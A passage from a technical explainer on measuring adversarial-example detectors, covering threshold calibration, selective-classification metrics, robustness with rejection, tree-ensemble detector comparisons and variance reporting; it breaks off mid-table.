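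They set the threshold at the 98% quantile of the scores of 100 clean images, to flag 2% of clean images. They claim that this ensures a rate of at most 2%, which is too strong even if new clean images come from the same distribution. A new clean score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps below, between and above the 100 scores. If the threshold is the 98th lowest score, three of these gaps are above it, so the expected rate is 3/101, or about 3%. The conformal rule would use the 99th lowest score instead, for an expected rate of 2/101, or just under 2%.

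A change in the type of image has a much larger effect. Each test used 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, and the paper reports precision and detection rate (under the name "recall"). The number of clean images flagged follows from these. In one test, the detector flagged 92 attacks with a precision of 69.1%, so it must have flagged about 133 images in total, 41 of them clean. These are four of the results for the version that uses a single layer of the model:

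| Images used for the threshold | Test images | Attack used to select features | Attack in the test | Clean images flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaVA | SSA-CWA | SSA-CWA | 2 | 99 |
| LLaVA | Medical | SSA-CWA | SSA-CWA | 41 | 92 |
| LLaVA | Medical | M-Attack | M-Attack | 1 | 66 |
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | 3 | 35 |

LLaVA and NIPS17 are collections of natural images. In the second row, the researchers set the threshold on LLaVA and tested on medical images, and coverage fell from the intended 98% to 59%. Clean medical images activated more of the selected features than clean natural images did, so the threshold was too low for them. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the precision of 69% would drop to about 0.2%.

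In the third row, where the researchers had selected the features using a different attack, the same change of images shifted the scores of the medical images downwards instead. This kept false alarms low but let a third of the attacks through. A shift in normal data can therefore worsen either the false alarm rate or the detection rate, depending on what the score measures. In the last row, the clean images were of the same type as before and the threshold worked roughly as intended, but the new attack activated too few of the selected features to stand out.

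Averaging the scores from three layers reduced false alarms in the second row from 41 to 13, which is still several times the target. In another test, the combined detector flagged 22 clean images. A simpler detector, which compares the model's activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images, did even worse. When calibrated on medical images and tested on LLaVA images, it caught every M-Attack image, but with a precision of 50.0%. Since the test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the detector must have flagged all 200, which gives a coverage of zero.

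The obvious remedy is to calibrate on recent inputs from where the system will run. An operator can also watch the share of inputs that the system flags, but a sudden rise could mean either a change in normal inputs or a wave of attacks, and somebody has to inspect the inputs to find out which. Recalibrating automatically on live traffic is risky because the traffic may include attacks. If 5 of the last 100 inputs were attacks and had the five highest scores, a threshold at the 98th lowest score would accept three of them.

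## How should a system that may refuse inputs be scored as a whole?

The curve of detection rate against coverage describes only the detector, but users deal with the detector and the model together. The curve counts an accepted normal input as a success even if the model gets it wrong. Attacks that fail to change the prediction produce no adversarial examples, so the curve leaves them out. It also leaves out refusals of slightly changed inputs that the model would have classified correctly.

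These gaps can distort a comparison of detectors. Ambiguity, for instance, refuses the normal inputs with the least certain predictions, which probably prevents many wrong answers but doesn't improve its curve.

### Two meanings of coverage

Selective classification is the study of models that may decline to answer. In this field, coverage means the share of all inputs that the system answers, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Call this selective coverage. *Selective error* is the share of answered inputs that get a wrong answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives it as

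selective error = E[ℓ(x)·g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where g(x) is 1 if the system answers x and 0 if it refuses, and ℓ(x) is 1 if the model's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

With invented results for 1,000 inputs, one threshold might give these counts:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 830 | 25 | 45 | 900 |
| Adversarial examples | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
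| Failed attacks | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| All inputs | 840 | 45 | 115 | 1,000 |

On the detection curve, this threshold has a coverage of 855 / 900 = 95% and a detection rate of 60 / 80 = 75%. Its selective coverage is 885 / 1,000 = 88.5%, and its selective error is 45 / 885 = 5.1%. More than half of the wrong answers are on normal inputs, so even a perfect detection rate would not remove them.

Selective coverage also depends on how common attacks are. Without attacks, it would be 95% here, the same as ordinary coverage. If half of all inputs were attacks, with the same mix of successes and failures, selective coverage would fall to 62.5% and selective error would rise to 18%, even with the same model, detector and threshold.

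The error-coverage curve plots selective error against selective coverage at every threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* states that refusing more inputs reduces selective error, which is true with a good score but isn't guaranteed. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, a system that gives only that answer has a selective error of 100%.

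### Coverage at a fixed error rate

An operator may want a system to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping errors within a limit. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, measured how many inputs could be answered within such limits, using three detectors, which they call supervisors, on four image networks. Each test mixed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 outliers, which were house numbers, other photographs or random noise. None were adversarial examples, but the same measures would work for attacks. A system that answers every CIFAR-10 image and rejects every outlier answers half the inputs, so its selective coverage is 50%.

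One of their measures is selective coverage at the threshold where accuracy returns to the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone. A more accurate network must meet a stricter target, so it can score worse on this measure. They therefore also reported selective coverage at a 10% error rate for every network.

The choice of measure affects how detectors compare. With a DenseNet and house numbers as outliers, the ODIN detector had an ROC AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.953 for the highest class probability. But their selective coverages at the fixed error rate were almost the same, at 55.2% for ODIN and 55.4% for the highest class probability.

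However, the 10% limit on errors can't be a share of the accepted images. The highest figure in the paper's results table, 57.0% for a DenseNet tested with random noise, means that the system accepted about 11,400 of the 20,000 images. Only 10,000 were CIFAR-10 images, so at least 1,400 of the accepted images, or 12%, were noise. Henriksson and colleagues may have divided the errors by all 20,000 images instead.

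### Averaging over all thresholds

Researchers who develop a new score often want a single number that covers every threshold. The most common choice is the area under the error-coverage curve (AURC), the average selective error over all selective coverages. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a few confident mistakes can dominate the AURC. At low selective coverage, the system gives very few answers, so one wrong answer makes the selective error very high.

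In an invented example, two systems make ten predictions each, ranked from the most to the least confident:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong predictions | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a random right prediction ranks above a random wrong one | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.17 |

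System B makes more mistakes and is worse at ranking them, yet it has the better AURC.

The last row is the measure that Traub and colleagues propose. It divides the number of wrong answers by all inputs rather than by answered inputs, which would give 45 / 1,000 = 4.5% in the earlier table. Averaging this share over all selective coverages gives

AUGRC = (1 − A)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy without refusals and A is the chance in the third row. It equals half the probability that the more confident of two random predictions is wrong.

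Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal in practice. On CIFAR-10, a system with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC, because the other system had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

AUGRC still averages over selective coverages that no operator would choose, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial version for cases where part of the range is irrelevant. AUGRC also gives confident mistakes less weight, which is not clearly an advantage under attack, because a strong attacker tries to produce those mistakes.

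### Robust accuracy with detection

The measures so far use a fixed set of inputs. Robust accuracy instead assumes that an attacker picks the worst change to each input within a limit δ. Without a detector, it is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does. *Robust accuracy with detection* extends this to systems that can refuse. A test input counts as a success if

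1. the system accepts the unchanged input and classifies it correctly, and
2. for every changed version within δ, the system either gives the correct answer or refuses.

This measure, which Tramèr introduced in 2022, does not penalize a system for refusing a changed input. A system that answered every test image correctly but refused any version that had been changed even slightly would score 100%, even though a speck of dust on the camera could make it refuse.

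*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports this weakness in a real method, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019). The method trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples, then refuses inputs on which its confidence is below a threshold. The low confidence is meant to extend to kinds of attack that the network never saw in training.

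On the MNIST digits, the method refused only 1.82% of unchanged inputs. Against changes of up to 0.4 of each pixel's range, its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, Chen and colleagues found a change no larger than 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white, that made the system refuse. An attacker could therefore block almost any image with a tiny change. The result doesn't show that the system refuses most images with a little random noise, because they searched for the worst change. If a self-driving car's system refuses an image of a speed limit sign, a human may have to take over.

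### Charging for refusals

Chen and colleagues propose *stratified rejection*, which means penalizing a refusal more heavily the smaller the change to the input. Their main measure, robustness with rejection, requires the system to answer correctly for changes up to αδ, where α is between 0 and 1. For larger changes up to δ, the system may either answer correctly or refuse. Setting α = 0 gives robust accuracy with detection, and setting α = 1 makes every refusal a failure. The robustness curve plots the measure for all values of α.

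An operator who can set a penalty for refusals can reduce the robustness curve to one number, the total robust loss. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and refusing an input changed by size r has a penalty of ℓ(r), which falls from 1 for an unchanged input to 0 for a change of size δ. For each test input, the attacker picks the outcome with the larger penalty, and the total robust loss is the average of these penalties. If the refusal penalty falls linearly, ℓ(r) = 1 − r/δ, the total robust loss is one minus the area under the curve.

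Refusing inputs can still help under these rules. Suppose a model classifies every normal input correctly, and each is at least 0.75δ from the decision boundary. If the system refuses everything within 0.25δ of the boundary, it still answers correctly after any change up to 0.5δ, and no change within δ makes it give a wrong answer. Without refusals, an attacker could fool the model on every input less than δ from the boundary.

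Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a defence called CPR. It searches near each input for a small change that alters the prediction, and refuses the input if it finds one. On MNIST, the search takes 20 gradient steps, so CPR is much slower than a confidence threshold. These are some of the MNIST results, where TRADES is a form of adversarial training:

| Limit δ | Method | Normal inputs refused | Robustness, α = 0 | Robustness, α = 0.05 | Loss, straight-line cost |
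|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Confidence-calibrated training | 1.82% | 75.5% | 0.6% | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | TRADES with CPR | 1.63% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | TRADES with confidence threshold | 1.86% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | TRADES with CPR | 1.63% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 0.29 |

At the limit of 0.4, CPR does far better than confidence-calibrated training once small changes count. At 0.3, CPR does slightly better than a confidence threshold if there is no penalty for refusing larger changes. With a linear penalty, its loss is about three times the threshold's, because it refuses many larger changes that the network could have classified correctly. Publishing the whole robustness curve avoids choosing one penalty for every user.

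### Rectified rejection

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that a system should refuse inputs it would misclassify, rather than those someone has changed. The distinction matters for adversarially trained networks because they can still classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

An ideal score for this purpose is the true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When a network's confidence in its prediction is above ½, its true confidence is above ½ if the prediction is right and below ½ if it is wrong. But nobody can calculate the true confidence without knowing the correct label. Pang and colleagues therefore train a small additional network to estimate it:

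rectified confidence = confidence × A(x), with A(x) between 0 and 1.

Suppose the confidence is 0.9. If the prediction is right, the ideal A(x) is 1 and the rectified confidence stays at 0.9. If it is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.1, so the ideal A(x) is at most 0.11 and the rectified confidence falls to 0.1 or less.

They prove that if A(x) is within an error ξ of its ideal value, with ξ below 1, then rectified confidence perfectly separates right from wrong predictions among inputs with a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). But the assumption is close to the conclusion, because for a very confident prediction it requires A(x) to be above ½ if the prediction is right and below ½ if it is wrong.

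Pang and colleagues mainly measure accuracy among accepted inputs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they report an accuracy of 58.21% with rectified confidence and 57.30% with ordinary confidence. On unchanged images, the accuracies are 86.91% and 86.52%. In a similar test with a weaker attack, accuracy was 88.75% with true confidence and 57.23% with ordinary confidence, so rectified confidence achieves very little of the possible gain.

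The threshold probably comes from unchanged images. For a network without adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 0.22% with no refusals to 0.18% with a confidence threshold. If the system had accepted 95% of the correct predictions on those attacked images, accuracy would have been at least 0.209%. If the threshold does come from unchanged images, the measure doesn't limit how many correctly classified attacked images the system refuses, so it too can reward refusing too much.

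Chen and colleagues later tested both scores with attacks designed for each. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 48.8% for rectified confidence and 50.0% for ordinary confidence, so the small advantage of rectified confidence had disappeared. The difference is 12 images out of 1,000 in a single run, which doesn't show that rectified confidence is worse.

### Matching the measure to the question

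| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many normal inputs will get no answer? | One minus coverage, at the chosen threshold |
| Which detector catches more adversarial examples for a given model? | Detection rate at a fixed coverage |
| How often will an answer be wrong? | Selective error, with a realistic share of attacks |
| How many inputs can the system answer within an error limit? | Selective coverage at that error rate |
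| Which system is better overall, before anyone picks a threshold? | AUGRC, or a partial version |
| Can an attacker get a wrong answer accepted? | Robust accuracy with detection |
| Can an attacker also block an input with a tiny change? | Robustness curve |

Researchers can calculate the first five from the scores, predictions and labels of a single test set. The last two require a new search for the worst change to each input, and the robustness curve also requires a search for changes that make the system refuse. An attack that only looks for wrong answers would have missed the problem with confidence-calibrated training.

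## What did the head-to-head tests on tree ensembles find?

Devos and colleagues compared the OC-score with ambiguity, isolation forest, LOF and ML-LOO in a 2022 preprint and a 2023 paper. The OC-score had the best overall results both times. Ambiguity was better against attacks that produce low-confidence predictions, and on some robust models another method did almost as well as the OC-score.

### Two experiments side by side

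Both experiments simulate a model already in use. The researchers split each dataset into five folds, trained an ensemble on four of them without any adversarial examples, and attacked inputs from the fifth. They repeated this until every fold had served once as the test set. Each detector then scored a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs.

| | 2022 preprint | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | phoneme, spambase and six others | calhouse, electricity and the same six |
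| Models | XGBoost, random forest, GROOT | The same three |
| Attacks | One tool, three sizes of change | Four attacks |
| Adversarial examples per fold | 3 sets of 500 | 4 sets of 500 |
| Normal inputs per fold | 2,500 with each set (fewer for phoneme and spambase) | 2,000 |
| Main results | AUC and detection-coverage curves, as plots | AUC, as tables |

The six shared datasets are covtype (types of forest), higgs (particle physics), ijcnn1, webspam and two sets of images, mnist2v4 (handwritten 2s and 4s) and fmnist2v4 (pullovers and coats). One of the two new datasets is calhouse, where the task is to predict whether Californian house prices are above the median. The new datasets replaced phoneme and spambase, perhaps because the new design needed 2,000 normal inputs per fold. Phoneme and spambase were the smallest datasets in the preprint, with only 1,080 and 920.

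All the attacks in the preprint came from Veritas, a tool the same group had built. For each model, Veritas produced the closest adversarial examples and the two stronger sets, which allowed two and five times the median distance. Computing the 180,000 adversarial examples for the full experiment took almost 46 hours, or about 0.9 seconds each.

For the 2023 paper, Devos and colleagues added attacks by other researchers:

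| Attack | Access to the model's structure | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|
| LT | Yes | Very close to the original, low confidence |
| Kantchelian | Yes | The closest possible, low confidence |
| Veritas | Yes | The most confident mistake within a fixed distance |
| Cube | No | High confidence, sometimes unlike the training data |

Half of the adversarial examples in each test set are therefore low-confidence mistakes, and the other half are high-confidence. In the preprint, only a third of the examples, the closest set, were chosen to lie just past the decision boundary.

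### Results over all four attacks

The 2023 paper has 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight datasets and three types of ensemble. Each cell of this table gives the AUC of the OC-score, then that of the best competing detector, which is ambiguity unless the table names another.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| calhouse | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
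| electricity | 0.94 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| covtype | 1.00 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.84 (LOF) |
| higgs | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.84 (isolation forest) |
| ijcnn1 | 0.98 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| mnist2v4 | 0.99 / 0.89 (ML-LOO) | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| fmnist2v4 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.77 |
| webspam | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.90 (LOF) |

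The OC-score leads in AUC in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by at least 0.05 in 17 of them and by 0.01 to 0.03 in the other six. It ties with ambiguity in the remaining comparison, on ijcnn1 with GROOT. The standard deviation of the OC-score's AUC over the five folds is at most 0.02 in every comparison.

Averaged over the eight datasets, the OC-score has an AUC of 0.96 on XGBoost, 0.97 on random forests and 0.94 on GROOT. Ambiguity averages 0.81, 0.88 and 0.84. The other three detectors average between 0.57 and 0.69 on XGBoost, not far above the 0.50 that random scores would get.

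The tie involves a model that few people would want to use, the GROOT ensemble trained on ijcnn1. The preprint's version, which had shallower trees, was right 91% of the time, but about 90% of the examples in ijcnn1 belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be almost as accurate. The same ensemble and dataset produced the strangest figure in the 2023 results, an AUC of 0.04 for ML-LOO, whose scores ranked the inputs almost exactly backwards.

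These results come from general-purpose datasets. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later had much more mixed results with the OC-score on network traffic.

### Unsure and confident mistakes

The overall averages combine results that differ greatly between the two kinds of attack. In this table, "low" covers the LT and Kantchelian attacks and "high" covers Veritas and Cube. The figures are AUCs averaged over the datasets.

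| Detector | XGBoost, low | XGBoost, high | Random forest, low | Random forest, high | GROOT, low | GROOT, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LOF | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

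Ambiguity is the best detector of low-confidence attacks on all three types of ensemble. These attacks are easy to detect on XGBoost because it is very confident about most normal inputs, so an uncertain prediction stands out. The OC-score adds most on high-confidence attacks. On XGBoost, it scores 0.97 on these attacks, while the next best detector, LOF, scores 0.69 and ambiguity falls to 0.63.

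Its advantage on high-confidence attacks shrinks as the models become more robust. Its lead over LOF is 0.28 on XGBoost, 0.17 on random forests and 0.03 on GROOT.

How much the overall ranking depends on the mix of attacks is easy to work out. For a mixture of attacks, the AUC is the weighted average of the AUCs for each kind. If a share s of the attacks are low-confidence ones, ambiguity and the OC-score have equal AUCs on XGBoost when

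0.98s + 0.63(1 − s) = 0.94s + 0.97(1 − s).

The solution is s = 0.34/0.38, or about 89%. The corresponding shares are 95% for random forests and 82% for GROOT. The equal mix in the 2023 paper is far from all three shares, so the OC-score would still have been ahead on average with a moderately different mix. An operator who faced only attacks that stop at the decision boundary would do better with ambiguity, which also takes almost no computation.

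The OC-score does slightly better on confident mistakes with XGBoost and slightly worse with random forests. The drop may occur because a random forest makes a confident mistake only when the example reaches leaves that favour the wrong class in most trees, and some of these combinations of leaves may resemble those of real examples of that class.

### The sliding-window test

Devos and colleagues also looked at the whole range of confidence instead of dividing the attacks into two groups. They did this for XGBoost as follows:

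1. Sort all the test inputs, normal and adversarial together, from the least to the most confident prediction.
2. For each detector, use its median score over the whole test set as the threshold.
3. Slide a window of fixed size along the sorted inputs. At each position, calculate the share of inputs in the window that the detector labels correctly.

Accuracy in a window counts missed attacks and false alarms equally.

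The accuracy of ambiguity depends almost entirely on the mixture of inputs. Ambiguity is a function of confidence alone, and sorting inputs by one also sorts them by the other. A threshold at the median therefore flags every input in the less confident half and accepts every input in the more confident half. In any window within the less confident half, accuracy equals the share of adversarial examples. In the more confident half, it equals the share of normal inputs in the window.

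Suppose a test set has 2,000 normal inputs, 1,000 low-confidence attacks and 1,000 high-confidence attacks. If the low-confidence attacks fill the lowest quarter of the ranking and the others are spread evenly among the normal inputs, the accuracy of ambiguity would be:

| Part of the ranking | Adversarial share | Decision by ambiguity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 100% | Flag all | 100% |
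| Second quarter | 33% | Flag all | 33% |
| Upper half | 33% | Accept all | 67% |

The real results have a similar shape. Ambiguity performs well at the start of the ranking, declines sharply towards the middle, where windows contain about as many normal inputs as attacks, and recovers only a little after that.

The OC-score had high accuracy over the whole confidence range, and only ambiguity did better, in the windows with the lowest confidence. LOF did poorly at low confidence but could improve in the most confident windows, where a small fraction of the attacks were outliers in the ordinary sense. Isolation forest did poorly everywhere, and so did ML-LOO, except on mnist2v4.

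### Detection rate at a given coverage

An operator who wants to accept 95% of normal inputs needs to know how many attacks the detector would catch at that setting. The 2023 paper reports only AUC, and the same AUC is often compatible with a wide range of detection rates at that setting.

Let d be the detection rate at 95% coverage. At lower coverages the detection rate can be at most 1, and at higher coverages it can be at most d. The area under the curve is therefore at most 0.95 + 0.05d, which gives

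d ≥ (AUC − 0.95) / 0.05.

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a detection rate of at least 80% at this coverage, or 70% if the paper rounded it up from 0.985. An AUC of 0.96 guarantees only 20%, and one of 0.95 or less guarantees no minimum. The OC-score has an AUC of at least 0.99 in nine of the 24 comparisons and 0.94 or less in ten. The true detection rates are probably well above these minimums, but finding them requires the ROC curve.

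The preprint shows the curves in 24 plots. Devos and colleagues report that in nearly all cases, the OC-score had a higher detection rate than all the other detectors at every coverage. In the supplement, they describe it as always the best or as good as the best. They also call it the only detector that did well on every dataset with every type of ensemble.

However, the closest adversarial examples make up only a third of each averaged curve, and in the preprint, ambiguity was effective against them on every dataset. The OC-score can therefore have the best averaged curve even where ambiguity would catch more of the closest attacks.

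The preprint also plots AUC separately for each size of change. The OC-score's AUC was stable across the three sizes, while ambiguity's usually fell as the changes grew. With XGBoost, ML-LOO generally detected the closest attacks but did worse on the more distant ones.

### Outlier detectors and robust models

LOF and isolation forest did much better on GROOT than on XGBoost. LOF's average AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.80 and isolation forest's from 0.57 to 0.71, probably because GROOT models are robust and fooling them takes a larger change to the input.

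The effect is clear on the four non-image datasets used in both experiments. The distances in this table come from the preprint and are the median changes needed to fool each model, as a share of a feature's range. The AUCs come from the 2023 paper, which used somewhat different settings for the trees.

| Dataset | Distance: XGBoost | Distance: random forest | Distance: GROOT | LOF AUC: XGBoost | LOF AUC: random forest | LOF AUC: GROOT |
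|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| higgs | 0.0051 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| webspam | 0.0014 | 0.0041 | 0.083 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

On each of these datasets, both the distance and LOF's AUC increase from XGBoost to random forests and again to GROOT. The distance alone doesn't determine the AUC. With GROOT, the changes on webspam were about a sixth as large as those on covtype, but LOF did better on webspam, perhaps because its data points lie closer together. On the two image datasets, the median distances don't increase steadily in this order, and LOF's AUC improved less.

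GROOT also leaves the attacker with fewer options. In the image examples that Devos and colleagues examined, Veritas often found the same adversarial example whether it could change pixels by two or five times the median distance.

The OC-score doesn't benefit from larger changes in the same way, because it counts leaves and ignores how far the input has moved. On covtype, its AUC fell from 1.00 with XGBoost to 0.85 with GROOT. An input that moves by half a feature's range may end up among real examples of the other class and reach the same leaves. Comparing it with the original would make the change obvious, but the detector has only the altered input.

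Robustness also reduced accuracy on normal inputs, by amounts that varied widely between datasets. In the preprint, GROOT's accuracy was 69% on covtype, compared with 89% for XGBoost. It was 80% against 99% on webspam, and 97% against 99% on mnist2v4. For covtype or webspam, a model's owner might therefore prefer XGBoost with the OC-score to a robust ensemble with any of the detectors, at least against attackers who don't know about the detector.

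### How long detection takes

The preprint reports the average time to score one input, in milliseconds. These are the results for four of the eight datasets:

| Detector | phoneme | mnist2v4 | webspam | covtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Ambiguity | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Isolation forest | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| LOF | 0.013 | 0.31 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
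| ML-LOO | 0.064 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The OC-score and LOF are slow on covtype, which has the most reference data. ML-LOO is slowest on images, which have the most features. Ambiguity takes only a little arithmetic once the model has made its prediction. Its times on phoneme and mnist2v4 appear longer than the OC-score's, but this is probably noise, since the standard deviation of its time is larger than the average on every dataset.

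In the 2023 paper, Devos and colleagues limited LOF to at most 20,000 training examples, which cut its time to less than 0.14 milliseconds on the larger datasets. The OC-score still used its full reference set and took less than 0.2 milliseconds on six of the eight datasets. Ambiguity took less than 0.01 milliseconds and isolation forest less than 0.15. ML-LOO took 2.6 milliseconds on fmnist2v4, up from 1.7 in the preprint, after the researchers doubled that ensemble from 50 to 100 trees.

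None of these delays would matter to a lender that handles a few applications a second, but they might matter to a service with heavy traffic. On covtype with the full reference set, each input takes 0.97 milliseconds, so a computer like the one in the preprint could check about 1,000 inputs a second.

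## How much do results vary between runs, and how should that be reported?

If Devos and colleagues ran their experiments again, every AUC and detection rate would come out slightly different. At least five things can change:

| Source of variation | Example from the KU Leuven experiments |
|---|---|
| Data split | Which fold serves as the test set |
| Training seed | The random choices made while growing a random forest |
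| Detector seed | The random cuts in an isolation forest, or which 20,000 examples LOF keeps |
| Inputs chosen for attack | Which 500 test examples each attack starts from |
| Attack randomness | The random changes that the Cube attack tries |

Some combinations of detector and attack have fewer sources of variation between runs. Ambiguity has no detector seed, and the Kantchelian attack is an exact search, so repeating it should change the results very little.

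Moving to the next fold in cross-validation changes the data split and, with it, the ensemble, the detectors, the attacked inputs and the attacks. The spread over folds therefore reflects all five, but it can't show how much each contributes. To isolate the effect of the training seed, for example, one would train ten ensembles on the same four folds with everything else fixed.

The number of runs isn't always clear either. For their test of different class ratios, Devos and colleagues say they repeated the draw "five times for each fold", with a different model, reference set and adversarial examples each time. That sounds like 25 runs, but it may well mean five, one for each fold, because they reused the adversarial examples from the main experiment, which had one model per fold.

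### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a detector has AUCs of 0.93, 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.92 on five folds. The mean is 0.94, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.0010.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √(0.0010 / 4) | 0.016 | How far a single run typically falls from the mean |
| Standard error | 0.016 / √5 | 0.007 | How far the mean of five runs typically falls from the long-run mean |
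| 95% confidence interval | 0.94 ± 2.78 × 0.007 | 0.92 to 0.96 | A plausible range for the long-run mean |

The multiplier 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives the same formulas for independent runs.

Adding runs makes the standard error smaller but leaves the standard deviation about the same. For these five folds, the ± figure in "0.94 ± 0.02" could be the standard deviation or half the width of the confidence interval, since both round to 0.02. With the standard error, the result would be "0.94 ± 0.01". Readers can't tell which of the three a paper is reporting unless the figure is labelled.

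An operator who will train one model and deploy it should look at the standard deviation, because a single run may be unlucky. A researcher who wants to know which detector is better on average needs the standard error. Intervals with the same label can also estimate different quantities. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020), the ordinary ten-fold t-test is used to estimate the average error of the ten trained models. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, instead wanted to estimate the expected error of the learning method over all the training sets it might have received.

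### Why folds are not independent

In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three-quarters of their training examples. If those examples produce a good model in one fold, they will probably help in the others too. The five results then agree more closely than they would if each model were trained and tested on fresh data.

Let σ² be the variance of a single fold's result, r the correlation between any two folds, K the number of folds and S² the sample variance. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) gives the two relevant formulas:

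E(S²) = (1 − r)σ², Var(mean) = (1 + (K − 1)r)σ² / K.

When r is positive, the usual standard error, S/√K, is too small because the sample variance is too low and the true variance of the mean is higher than σ²/K. With five folds and r = 0.2, the true variance of the mean is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 times the usual estimate, so the standard error should be 1.5 times as large.

Nobody knows r in practice, and Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. Nadeau and Bengio had proposed a simple approximation. For J train-test splits with n₁ training and n₂ test examples,

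corrected standard error = S·√(1/J + n₂/n₁).

With five folds, n₂/n₁ is 1/4, so the factor is √0.45 = 0.67 instead of √0.2 = 0.45. The corrected interval for the five AUCs runs from 0.91 to 0.97.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the formula by assuming that the error on a test example depends only on that example and the size of the training set. Under this assumption, the correlation between two random splits is n₂/(n₁ + n₂) and comes entirely from the test examples they share. Cross-validation folds share no test examples, so the same assumption would give them a correlation of zero. Applying the formula to folds therefore means using n₂/(n₁ + n₂) as a plausible value for the effect of shared training data. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a large benchmark of such intervals, calls the correction factor heuristic even for random splits.

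The correction still does much better than no correction. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 small datasets from a collection of letter images and tested hypotheses about the error rates of a classification tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The tests should have rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected true hypotheses far more often, while the corrected test was usually about right or slightly cautious. The correction can also be too cautious. In a different kind of problem, it overstates the variance of the estimates in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* when there are three or more folds and many covariates.

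The correction matters most when researchers repeat cross-validation many times. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example of 50 paired comparisons with a mean difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The uncorrected t-statistic is 4.42, with a p-value of 0.000055. With one test example for every nine training examples, the corrected statistic is 1.73, with a p-value of 0.091. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a brain-imaging study with 20 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the corrected standard error is about 4.8 times the uncorrected one. Another thousand repeats would hardly reduce the corrected standard error, because the correction's n₂/n₁ term, the ratio of test to training examples, doesn't depend on the number of repeats.

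### How precise is one test set?

A single test set has sampling error even if the model and detector stay the same. The standard error of a share p, measured on n independent inputs, is √(p(1 − p)/n):

| Measured rate | Number of inputs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
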